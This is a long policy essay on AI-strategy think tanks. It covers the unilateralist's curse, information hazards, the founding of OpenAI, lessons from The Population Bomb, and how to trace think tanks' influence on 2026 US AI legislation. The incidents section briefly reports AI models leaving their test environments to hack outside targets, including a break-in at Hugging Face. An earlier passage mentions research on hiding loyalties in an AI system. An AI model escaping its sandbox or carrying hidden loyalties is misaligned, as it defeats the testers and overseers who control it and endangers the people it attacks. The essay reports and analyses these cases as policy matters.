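Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can share their evidence first and see whether they still disagree. If they can't talk, each can ask what the proposal is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, where the true values of proposals are spread around zero, each of four groups should act only if its estimate is above 1. Groups following this rule would publish the bad proposal about 9% of the time instead of 50%, and would still publish a good proposal of equal size, worth +1, about 94%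 of the time.

Groups can also keep their own views but leave the decision to a vote or an existing institution, an approach described as "comply in action, defy in thought". If their errors were independent, a majority of five groups would approve the bad proposal only 3% of the time. Biologists similarly deferred to a collective decision in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on safety guidelines. It met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

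The curse works in reverse when any one group can block a good action. If a proposal is truly worth +1 and all five groups must approve it, at least one will wrongly refuse with probability 0.58. Joint letters that any signatory can veto and treaties that every party must ratify have this problem. Laws on AI are also easy to block, so a single group can't impose one by publishing an overconfident paper. The original curse applies better to publishing dangerous information, or to a clumsy first meeting that makes an official less willing to listen to anyone else.

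The case for conformity is weaker in the historical record than in the model. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also think that people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, and that the curse may have offset this. Both points are plausible, but a group today can't use them to work out which bias it has. Jacob Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic might have voted against his public resignation,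 yet it got legislators' attention. The principle of conformity seems most useful for irreversible releases and least useful for criticism of powerful institutions.

### Information hazards

Rozendal and colleagues thought strategy research could do three kinds of harm. One is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. A group that maps possible catastrophes may discover a new one, and publishing it could inspire someone malicious or careless. A published plan can also help people who want it to fail. The researchers advised groups not to say publicly that their goals conflict with another party's, unless that party already knows about the group and its plans.

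The second harm is confusion. Bad research makes good research harder to find, and researchers who exaggerate how little anyone knows may persuade careful people to hold back while careless ones take the lead. The third is waste, since the money and talent could have gone elsewhere. Rozendal and colleagues thought it very likely that some projects were wasted in this sense, and that it would be hard to tell which, even afterwards.

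They still considered strategy research safer than more specific advice, because its general recommendations are less likely to be wrong and other people have time to correct them before anyone acts. This is true of a paper on priorities, but less so of Senate testimony that proposes a specific number, such as Kokotajlo's 10% limit on the computing power that companies use for research.

Published plans for controlling AI can also help the people they are meant to stop. *AI 2040* includes an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, which a government that meant to cheat could use. But a government deciding whether to sign would need the estimate just as much, and critics such as Tom Davidson used the plan's figures to find its weaknesses. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how someone might hide loyalties in an AI system. A capable plotter could probably think of that unaided,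 but many companies would not otherwise have checked for it. In both cases, publishing the general idea seems to help defenders more than attackers. Working instructions for hiding chips or loyalties would help attackers more, because they need that detail and most policymakers don't.

### Warnings and the founding of OpenAI

A warning can also lead people to build the thing it describes. Fear of AI helped to start both OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose race Kokotajlo wants to slow. Former OpenAI staff who wanted more attention to safety founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI's case is better documented, because a lawsuit made many of its founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The founders' own words give this sequence:

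- In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, as Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reported.
- Early in 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic.
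- On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk by email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".
- On 24 June Altman proposed a laboratory to build the first general AI, with safety as a central requirement. He also suggested delaying a planned letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. Musk agreed to everything.
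- In April 2016 Musk wrote that people should approach AI with caution and make sure that no one company or person controlled it. "That is why we created OpenAI," he added.

So both men had accepted the warning before they planned the company, and they gave it as a reason for starting it. OpenAI set out to catch the leader, a remedy they did not get from Bostrom, who had tentatively preferred slower progress and a leader far ahead of its rivals.

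The competition began at once. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make large counteroffers to the new staff, and he proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000–200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or lose.

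Musk later gave a more personal explanation. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, he said the company exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). The emails from 2015 are better evidence of his motives, because in court he was recalling a conversation from 11 years earlier and seeking more than $150 billion in damages, but they also show a strong fear of Google.

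Altman has credited the warnings more directly. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had done more than anyone to accelerate general AI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The claim fits the earlier record, though he may have been teasing a critic.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, months before *Superintelligence* came out, so at least one rich company was already trying to build general AI. Competition for researchers was also fierce, and an email from February 2016 mentions a Facebook researcher earning $800,000 a year. But according to Fortune (2025), Altman told Bloomberg that general AI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him about it. In a field that small, one more well-funded laboratory probably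 made a real difference. The warnings very likely influenced when OpenAI started and its stated purpose, but the evidence that there would have been no race without them is much weaker.

The founders did plan some precautions. OpenAI has released an email in which Altman promised a rule requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders had also announced that they would spread AI widely, and *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) criticised that plan within a week. When a correspondent sent Musk the article, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, fairly summarised its concern that, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He replied that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing its work was useful for recruitment in the meantime.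 The criticism reached the right people quickly, but it concerned how to run the laboratory, and by then nobody in the exchange was asking whether to start one.

### Whether such failures follow a pattern

The researcher Richard Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for cases where people achieve the opposite of their goal. Sometimes an enemy deliberately causes this. Sometimes people's own arguments and tools help others who want something else. Sometimes a movement turns against its own aim, perhaps because its members' status depends on the problem continuing. Ngo attributes AI safety's difficulty mostly to its arguments helping people with other goals. In his account, early advocates convinced people that AI would be enormously powerful but gave them few useful things to do about it, so some of those people founded AI companies.

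*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* offers simpler explanations. Activists work on hard problems against strong opposition, so they often lose and are nearby when the disaster happens. They also make mistakes, and opportunists borrow popular causes to raise money. The post argues that Ngo compares real movements with an imaginary one that makes no mistakes, and that it would be fairer to compare them with whoever would have taken their place. For AI that would have been optimistic futurists who barely noticed the danger, so on this view the safety community did much better than its likely replacement. The post also warns that people who did nothing could use the word “pessimization” to discourage anyone who tries something and fails.

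Ngo agreed with much of this in the comments. He accepted that the concept could demoralise people and said that nobody should rely on it to decide what to do. He wants to define the mechanisms more precisely and said that failing to do so should count against the idea.

Neither of them can show what would have happened without the early warnings. But Ngo's explanation of the AI case suggests a check that a think tank can make before publishing, which is to imagine what a reader would do if they believed the warning but rejected the remedy. In 2015 Altman believed the danger was real but did not believe anyone could stop AI, and to a reader with those beliefs, building it first looked responsible.

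### *The Population Bomb*

A warning that comes with a remedy can still do harm if the remedy is bad. *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife, Anne, who was not credited as co-author, forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Ehrlich preferred voluntary birth control but would accept compulsion if that failed. He thought the United States should have pressed India to carry out a proposal to sterilise all men with three or more children.

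Famines in the 1970s killed a small fraction of the number he forecast, partly because new varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests. But India and China did use coercion. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled India under emergency powers from 1975 to 1977, and in one year officials sterilised about eight million people, many of whom faced losing pay, permits or rations if they refused. China introduced its one-child policy around 1980 and enforced it in part through forced abortions and sterilisations.

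India and China would very likely have adopted these policies without *The Population Bomb*. India had run an official family planning programme since 1952, and President Johnson was already using food aid to put pressure on India in the mid-1960s. The historian Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), describes an international network of foundations, aid agencies and officials that had promoted population control since well before Ehrlich wrote. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh recounts that an important advocate of China's policy was Song Jian, a missile scientist who had learned about population modelling from European researchers, whose approach owed more to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study for the Club of Rome, than to Ehrlich. Ehrlich's book sold millions of copies and probably made drastic measures more acceptable to Western readers and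 donors.

The case also shows a limit of the principle of conformity. Many experts shared Ehrlich's alarm, so a vote among them in 1968 might well have supported strong measures. Experts are sometimes right to be alarmed, so the case does not show that warnings about AI are false, but it is a reason to ask what a policy would do to people if the forecast behind it were wrong.

### Early rules and late ones

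Dean Ball worries mainly that early AI laws could outlast the beliefs behind them. A legislature that acts before anyone knows how the danger will arise has to guess what to regulate, and it may give a lot of power to an agency that later misuses it. Companies then organise their work around the rules, and officials have reasons to defend them. In 2019, Rozendal and colleagues similarly listed premature national AI policies among the actions that are hard to reverse and could narrow everyone's later choices.

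The training-compute threshold is mild evidence for Ball's view. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations began as an example in a white paper and ended up in two state laws, despite weaknesses the paper had pointed out. This shows how easily legislators keep a number once it is familiar, though no disastrous rule has resulted.

Waiting also makes some choices hard to undo. While a government studies the problem, companies build data centres and sell chips, and customers come to depend on new products, all of which are much easier to limit beforehand than to remove later. Rozendal and colleagues accepted that when other people take actions that are hard to reverse, a group may have to act on too little information, if only to limit the damage. David Collingridge described the general dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when people don't yet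 know what it will do, but changing it has become difficult and expensive by the time they find out.

Whether acting or failing to act is the worse mistake depends largely on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a proposed law would cut that chance by a tenth, but has a 50% chance of locking in a bad system that would do 2% as much harm as the catastrophe. The expected harm from lock-in is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 of the harm from the catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe without the law is *p*, the expected benefit is 0.1*p*, so the law is worth passing if *p* is above 10%. Someone who puts *p* at 50% would expect the law to prevent five times as much harm as it causes, while someone who puts it at 1% would expect it to cause ten times as much as it prevents. The numbers are invented, but the example supports Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's diagnosis that he and Ball disagree mainly about the odds.

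People who agreed on the odds could still disagree about the law, because in the calculation a bad regulator is only a modest harm, while Ball fears concentrated power. If the law also added five percentage points to the chance of an irremovable dictatorship, and that were as bad as the original catastrophe, the law would not be worth passing even for someone who put *p* at 50%. The law's details also matter. If an expiry date halved the expected harm from lock-in in the first example, the law would be worth passing once *p* was above 5%.

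### Safeguards and what they cost

An expiry date, or sunset clause, makes a law lapse unless the legislature renews it. This limits the damage from a bad guess, but legislators don't always use the occasion to reconsider. In 2006, for example, Congress made permanent nearly all the Patriot Act surveillance powers that were due to expire. A sunset clause can also end a useful law, because opponents only have to block its renewal. The federal ban on certain assault weapons ended this way in 2004. For AI, expiry dates probably suit technical definitions and thresholds best. A limit on dangerous training, by contrast, might lapse just when it was most needed.

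Reversible steps have a similar drawback, since opponents can reverse them too. President Biden used an executive order for his reporting rule, and his successor revoked it. A think tank can ask which parts of a plan need to be easy to undo. Davidson's advice to restrict chips before software follows this reasoning, because a government can allow more data centres later.

Outside red-teaming means asking critics to attack a proposal before its release. It takes weeks or months, which matters when there is only a short time to influence a policy, and it doesn't oblige anyone to accept the criticism. Davidson raised his main objection to *AI 2040* when he read a draft, but he thought the published plan still had the problem. Reviewers from the same circle will also miss the errors they share with the authors. A group would learn more from someone who rejects its premises, and could print that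 person's strongest objection beside the proposal so that officials see it too.

Private consultation is the most direct protection against the unilateralist's curse. Before releasing something risky, a group can ask others who could have released it why they didn't. But the people it asks learn the dangerous information as well, and a habit of seeking permission gives a few senior people an informal veto. Some of the experts McLean interviewed already thought the field deferred too much to its leading thinkers. Consultation can also weaken a text until it has little substance, as happened when about ten organisations drafted a submission that named no specific risk. A deadline helps, as it did for the biologists of 1974, whose pause led to a definite meeting. For most policy papers, which contain no dangerous details, open criticism is probably better than a private vote.

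Published predictions let outsiders judge how reliable a group's judgement is. A think tank can state what it expects to happen, and by when, if governments follow its advice and if they don't. Because Ryan Greenblatt had put numbers on the AI strategies he compared, critics could see that Segerie's essay relied on an outdated figure. Wrong forecasts are embarrassing, which tempts people to make vague ones or none. Even a clear forecast can't be checked if it is about a policy that no government adopted.

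When advice fails, the group that gave it should withdraw it as publicly as it made it. In 2009 the Ehrlichs looked back at *The Population Bomb* and wrote that its most serious flaw may have been too much optimism about the future. Some groups concerned with AI have done better:

- Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to bring superintelligence about sooner. Within a few years he decided that it would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to safety.
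- MIRI announced in 2020 that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and it later moved its effort to public communication.
- The AI Futures Project reconsidered its advice to seek an international agreement before domestic regulation within a month of publishing it.

The first reversal was the most complete, and it came when few people outside a small circle were paying attention. In the other two cases, the groups changed either their own programme or advice that no government had yet followed. A recommendation is harder to withdraw once it has become law, since a legislature won't repeal a threshold just because a researcher has changed their mind. The officials who received the original advice may also never hear about the correction. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, keeps a public list of its mistakes. A strategy think tank could do the same and send each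 correction to everyone it briefed.

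## What the evidence shows about their influence

A think tank that withdraws bad advice still has to find out whether anyone followed it. Its donors want to know its counterfactual influence, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. That is harder to establish because nobody can observe the alternative, and policy is made in ways that make even a good guess difficult.

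Many groups ask for the same thing at once. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent the Senate a letter in which at least 18 organisations, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Future of Life Institute, called for binding government standards, independent evaluation of AI models, and federal rules that leave states free to go further. If Congress passes such a law, no signatory will be able to show that it would have failed without their support, although each can claim some credit.

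Politicians also rarely say where they got an idea. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from "experts, companies and researchers". He praised the suggestion to put independent monitors inside AI companies, but did not say who had made it.

The organisations themselves are the main source of evidence about their influence, and they need successes to show their donors. Some acknowledge the limits of this evidence. Sandberg warns that his history of FHI is neither unbiased nor complete, and Segerie, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, calls the effect of advocacy "mostly illegible".

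### Tracing an idea from a paper to a policy

Political scientists study such cases with a method called process tracing. The researcher works out each step by which an idea could have travelled from its author to a law, then looks for the drafts, emails, meeting records and witnesses that each step should have left behind. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) classifies evidence by how much it proves. Failing a "hoop test" refutes a claim, but passing it proves little. For example, a think tank's paper can't have inspired a bill that is older than the paper. A "smoking gun", such as an official's email with the think tank's wording pasted into a draft, nearly proves the claim, but its absence means little because most such emails stay private.

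When a law matches a think tank's paper, shared unusual details, including mistakes, are much better evidence of influence than shared popular proposals, because they were less likely to appear in the law anyway. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a think tank was the source of a clause. If the clause was 60% likely to appear without the think tank, because a dozen other groups wanted it, finding it in the bill raises that chance only to 29%. If the clause was unusual and had only a 5% chance of appearing otherwise, finding it raises the chance to 83%.

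Interviews can fill gaps in the documents, but an official who is asked "Did this report influence you?" may say yes out of politeness. It is better to ask first where the policy came from and see whether the official mentions the report unprompted.

This method will miss influence that nobody remembers. In the 1970s the sociologist Carol Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas interviewed 155 officials in mental health agencies about their use of research. Few could name a decision that a particular study had settled, yet many said research affected their work. Weiss concluded that research mostly changes how people see a problem, and she called this its "enlightenment function". Ideas reach officials gradually, through colleagues, conferences and newspapers, until they seem like common sense.

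Weiss's view suits strategy think tanks, which often hope to change how governments think about AI, but an organisation that has changed nothing can also use it as an excuse. She also noted that bad ideas spread the same way as good ones. Sandberg gives an example from a sister programme of FHI, where Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. Their figure became famous, and Sandberg says many people misunderstood it.

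Research on American politics gives a rough idea of what to expect. In *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), Andrew Rich found that experts have the most influence early in a debate, before politicians take sides. After that, politicians use research mainly to support positions they already hold. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that policy had not changed on more than half of them after four years, so a think tank whose proposals are not adopted in that time is doing about as well as most lobbyists.

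### Three cases

Evidence of a think tank's influence is strong if a draft shows, or a recipient confirms, that the advice changed something, moderate if the think tank had documented contact with the institution and the result closely matches its advice, and weak if the result merely resembles the advice and came after it.

In 2020 Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. In it he recommended looking for ways to represent future generations in international institutions and making a senior official in each major power responsible for existential risks. He also advised the United Nations on the subject. In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General's report *Our Common Agenda* called for an effort to define the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks to humanity. It also proposed a regular report on global risks, an envoy for future generations,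 and a new role for the Trusteeship Council, a UN body that has had no work since 1994. Three years later, member states adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations and left the Trusteeship Council unchanged.

Ord's contact with the UN is partly on record. The UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2020* includes an essay by him on existential risk, and Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted him by name to the General Assembly 12 days after *Our Common Agenda* came out. But there are other good explanations for the ideas in *Our Common Agenda*. Member states had asked for it during the Covid-19 pandemic, when global risks were an obvious theme. A Secretary-General's report had discussed a high commissioner for future generations in 2013, and UN leaders already called climate change an existential threat. There is moderate evidence that Ord helped bring a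 broader idea of existential risk into the UN's vocabulary. The evidence that any of the proposed institutions came from him is weak, because no public draft or official's account ties him to a particular proposal.

Ord was also a co-author of *Future Proof* (June 2021), a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. It asked the British government to appoint a chief risk officer, set up an independent institute for extreme risks, require companies to screen all orders for synthetic DNA, and bring more AI expertise into government. Later British policy moved in this direction but stopped short of the main requests:

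| *Future Proof* asked for | The government later did |
|---|---|
| A chief risk officer | Created a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office (2022) |
| An independent institute for extreme risks | Nothing comparable |
| Compulsory DNA screening | Published voluntary guidance (2024) |
| More attention to extreme risks from AI | Said in its National AI Strategy (2021) that it took the long-term risk of unaligned general AI seriously |

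CLTR worked closely with officials, but the main evidence of what they took from its work is its own account. The government had promised a new resilience strategy in March 2021, three months before *Future Proof*, so a resilience framework of some kind was already coming. A House of Lords committee on risk planning, at work since October 2020, also recommended a chief risk officer, and the pandemic had made the subject urgent. The sentence about unaligned AI is the most suggestive match, since few governments wrote such things in 2021 and it appeared only three months after *Future Proof*. CLTR may well have helped, but the evidence is moderate for that sentence and weak for the rest.

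The third case, *AI 2027*, has the best evidence that a senior official read the work. In May 2025, a month after it came out, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

It is harder to say what policy *AI 2027* could have changed, because the scenario is, in its own words, "not a recommendation or exhortation" (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It could change what Vance expected but gave him no policy to adopt. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, promised some money for research on understanding and controlling AI, but many people had asked for that, and no document connects it with *AI 2027*. There is strong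 evidence that the scenario reached the vice president, but none that it changed a policy. His answer to Douthat also shows that a reader can take the danger seriously and still conclude that America has to keep racing.

### The proposals of late 2026

Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it in December 2026. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September, is a separate and voluntary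 arrangement. Most of the main ideas in these documents had several earlier advocates:

| Provision | Where it appears | Some earlier advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger state laws survive | All three proposals | ARI and its co-signatories |
| Private bodies verify safety | FRONTIER, MONITOR | Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such verifiers |
| Government approval before release | MONITOR | OpenAI in 2023; Anderljung and colleagues |
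| Limits on the growth of capabilities, or on what goes into AI development | SAFE AI | Kokotajlo; AI company employees; Anthropic's Dario Amodei |
| External safety auditors | The Accord, on a voluntary basis | Many safety groups and experts |

The FRONTIER Act is the most clearly documented case. It began in June as the Trahan–Obernolte draft, which took its safety rules from leading state laws, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a new version in July that overrode less state law and had tighter rules on audits. In *What They're Saying*, from the same office, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, said the bill incorporated a lot of the feedback from various groups. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, also credited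 the sponsors with taking feedback seriously.

This is strong evidence that outside comments changed the bill, because the text changed and people on both sides said why. It is much weaker evidence that any single group changed it, because Trahan's office chose the quotations and the groups had a reason to flatter a sponsor they still hoped to persuade. The most distinctive match is with Fathom, which had promoted independent verification bodies before the bill existed and whose chief executive praised the bill for creating a market for them. But no public draft shows that the sponsors got the idea from Fathom.

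Trahan's next change was larger. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July bill would still override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline that would keep any state law more protective than the federal one, as ARI's coalition had asked in September. But her party had just won both chambers of Congress. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected to their leadership the day before, had also said he would reject a federal ceiling on state rules (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). Campaigners probably made it harder for Trahan to keep the July version, but the election may have been enough to make her drop it.

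The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the three to what strategy think tanks had recommended. It would let the federal testing centre require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Computing power is such an input, so the centre could in principle impose a limit like the one Kokotajlo proposed to Josh Hawley's Senate subcommittee in September. However, the Act comes from three members of the House. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer cites recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" but names no organisation.

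Amodei is an equally plausible source of the provision. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he published a plan on 30 November that included a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves and independent evaluators inside the companies. Both resemble parts of the SAFE AI Act. The Act's sponsors had released their outline 11 days earlier, and they released the full draft in the same week as his plan. Kokotajlo, Amodei and the company employees had all publicly argued for a slower pace for months. No link can be shown between the provision and any think tank.

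The same is true of the MONITOR Act. Schiff's remarks in September show that he was listening to somebody, but licensing had been under discussion since 2023. Hashim and colleagues also note that his bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

The public record doesn't show any think tank's involvement in the Accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the company heads who signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai, and describes its measures as largely voluntary, such as internal and external audits. Think tanks had helped make outside audits a familiar idea, which would be the kind of influence Weiss described. But they had mostly wanted the audits to be compulsory, and AVERI still does.

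### Counting members of Congress

Influence is hard to prove in single cases, but overall shifts in opinion may be easier to measure. By mid-2026, 40 sitting members of Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, or the loss of control over AI. Segerie takes this count from a tracker by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and reports that the number has doubled roughly every 5.5 months, from a handful in early 2023.

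The number of members who had spoken rose from about five to 40 in the roughly 40 months since early 2023, so it doubled about every 13 months on average. The faster rate, a doubling every 5.5 months, can therefore describe only part of that period, perhaps the most recent part. It also can't last long, because at that rate all 535 members would have spoken by the spring of 2028.

The count shows that more members are willing to mention the subject, but not what they think about it or what they will vote for. In June 2025 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* at a House hearing, described its robot army as a form of AGI, and warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate the technology (U.S. Congress, 2025). A member can discuss AGI in this way and conclude that America should build it faster.

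*What Washington Says About AGI* tried to separate these attitudes by having one AI model collect each member's public statements and another score them. It found only about 20 members who took AGI seriously, and some, such as the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, worried only about losing a race to China. The author calls the method subjective and noisy, and a different definition could easily double or halve the number. There are far fewer committed supporters on any definition. Segerie counts roughly three members at his Level 3.

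The count also can't show who changed the members' minds, although the 2025 hearing offers a clue. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network testified, and Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes two members' responses to the hearing. Jill Tokuda told Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Dusty Johnson suspected that the hearing had frightened many of his colleagues. Politicians rarely credit a named adviser as directly as Tokuda did. But because the AI Policy Network's own staff help to prompt some of the remarks it counts, its tracker partly measures its own work.

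Advisers with this kind of access don't get to choose the subject. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Min, reports that at a meeting where Beall was one of the advisers, lawmakers also asked about AI pornography, federal workers who give sensitive data to chatbots, and AI's energy use.

### Incidents, company leaders and voters

Politicians credit events for their actions much more readily than they credit think tanks. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support the June draft, after her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had tried for months to find a Democrat. Lieu introduced a bill for an AI "kill switch" two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, Rep. Greg Casar's office called for hearings because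 of such incidents, including three in which Anthropic's models had left their test environment to hack someone else. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that people close to negotiations on a Senate bill said Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the main motive for the bill.

An incident can give lawmakers a reason to act and influence when they do, but the resulting bill may still be poorly drafted. Lieu's bill would apply to incidents outside structured testing, and to AI systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. Specialists can catch mistakes like this. That influence is more modest than what most think tanks advertise, but it is probably common.

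Company leaders have better access than think tanks and get results faster, though they don't always get their way. On 14 September, after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for a slower pace, Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president (Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026)). About two weeks later he signed the Accord with them, which gave them a public commitment to safety but no binding slowdown.

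Anthropic had less success with Congress. It circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published the text in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Within seven weeks, Congress had received two proposals stronger than either.

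Voters may have changed the politics of AI the most. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Wiblin is more cautious and ranks AI perhaps fourth or fifth among the causes of the Democrats' victory. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Most strategy think tanks had not recommended this, and the Institute for Progress had warned against broad bans. Public concern has made it easier to pass some kind of AI law, but people worried about electricity bills and jobs may want a different law from people worried about extinction.

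These influences are hard to separate from the think tanks' own influence. MIRI's book reportedly helped to win over Casar, and incidents probably had more effect on members who had already heard a similar warning. Giving each cause a fixed share of the credit would obscure this, because a warning may have no effect until an incident makes it believable.

### Advice that went nowhere

Failures are more common than successes but get less publicity. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. The three December proposals have not become law either. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, which could be too late even if Congress passed it unchanged.

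Some advice meets opposition unrelated to its merits. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a large Democratic-leaning think tank, called for a joint committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming House committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee, lost the Democratic leadership vote on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who had not said where he stood.

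Governments can also reverse a think tank's success. In 2023 OpenAI was openly asking for licences, the European Union was rewriting its AI Act to cover the newest models, and governments met for a summit on AI safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, describes how the US federal government then turned to opposing state rules, while the international meetings moved on to investment and national sovereignty. The training-compute threshold outlasted the American order that introduced it only because states had copied it. An evaluation in early 2024 would have credited think tanks with several successes that were gone two years later.

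Other recommendations are adopted without the parts that would make them effective. Britain's guidance on DNA screening is voluntary, so a careless supplier can ignore it, which compulsory screening was meant to prevent. The Accord's audits may be similarly weak if companies can choose their auditors and what to show them. A think tank that counts both as wins is counting policies that were adopted in name, whether or not they work.

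A fairer test would start from a complete list of recommendations made before anyone knows which will succeed, such as the 23 measures that Fist and colleagues published in August 2026. In 2028, an outsider could count how many of these the government had implemented and do the same for 23 similar measures that the Institute for Progress had not promoted. If the government had implemented six from the first list and five from the second, the institute could report six successes in its annual report, but its support would have made little visible difference.
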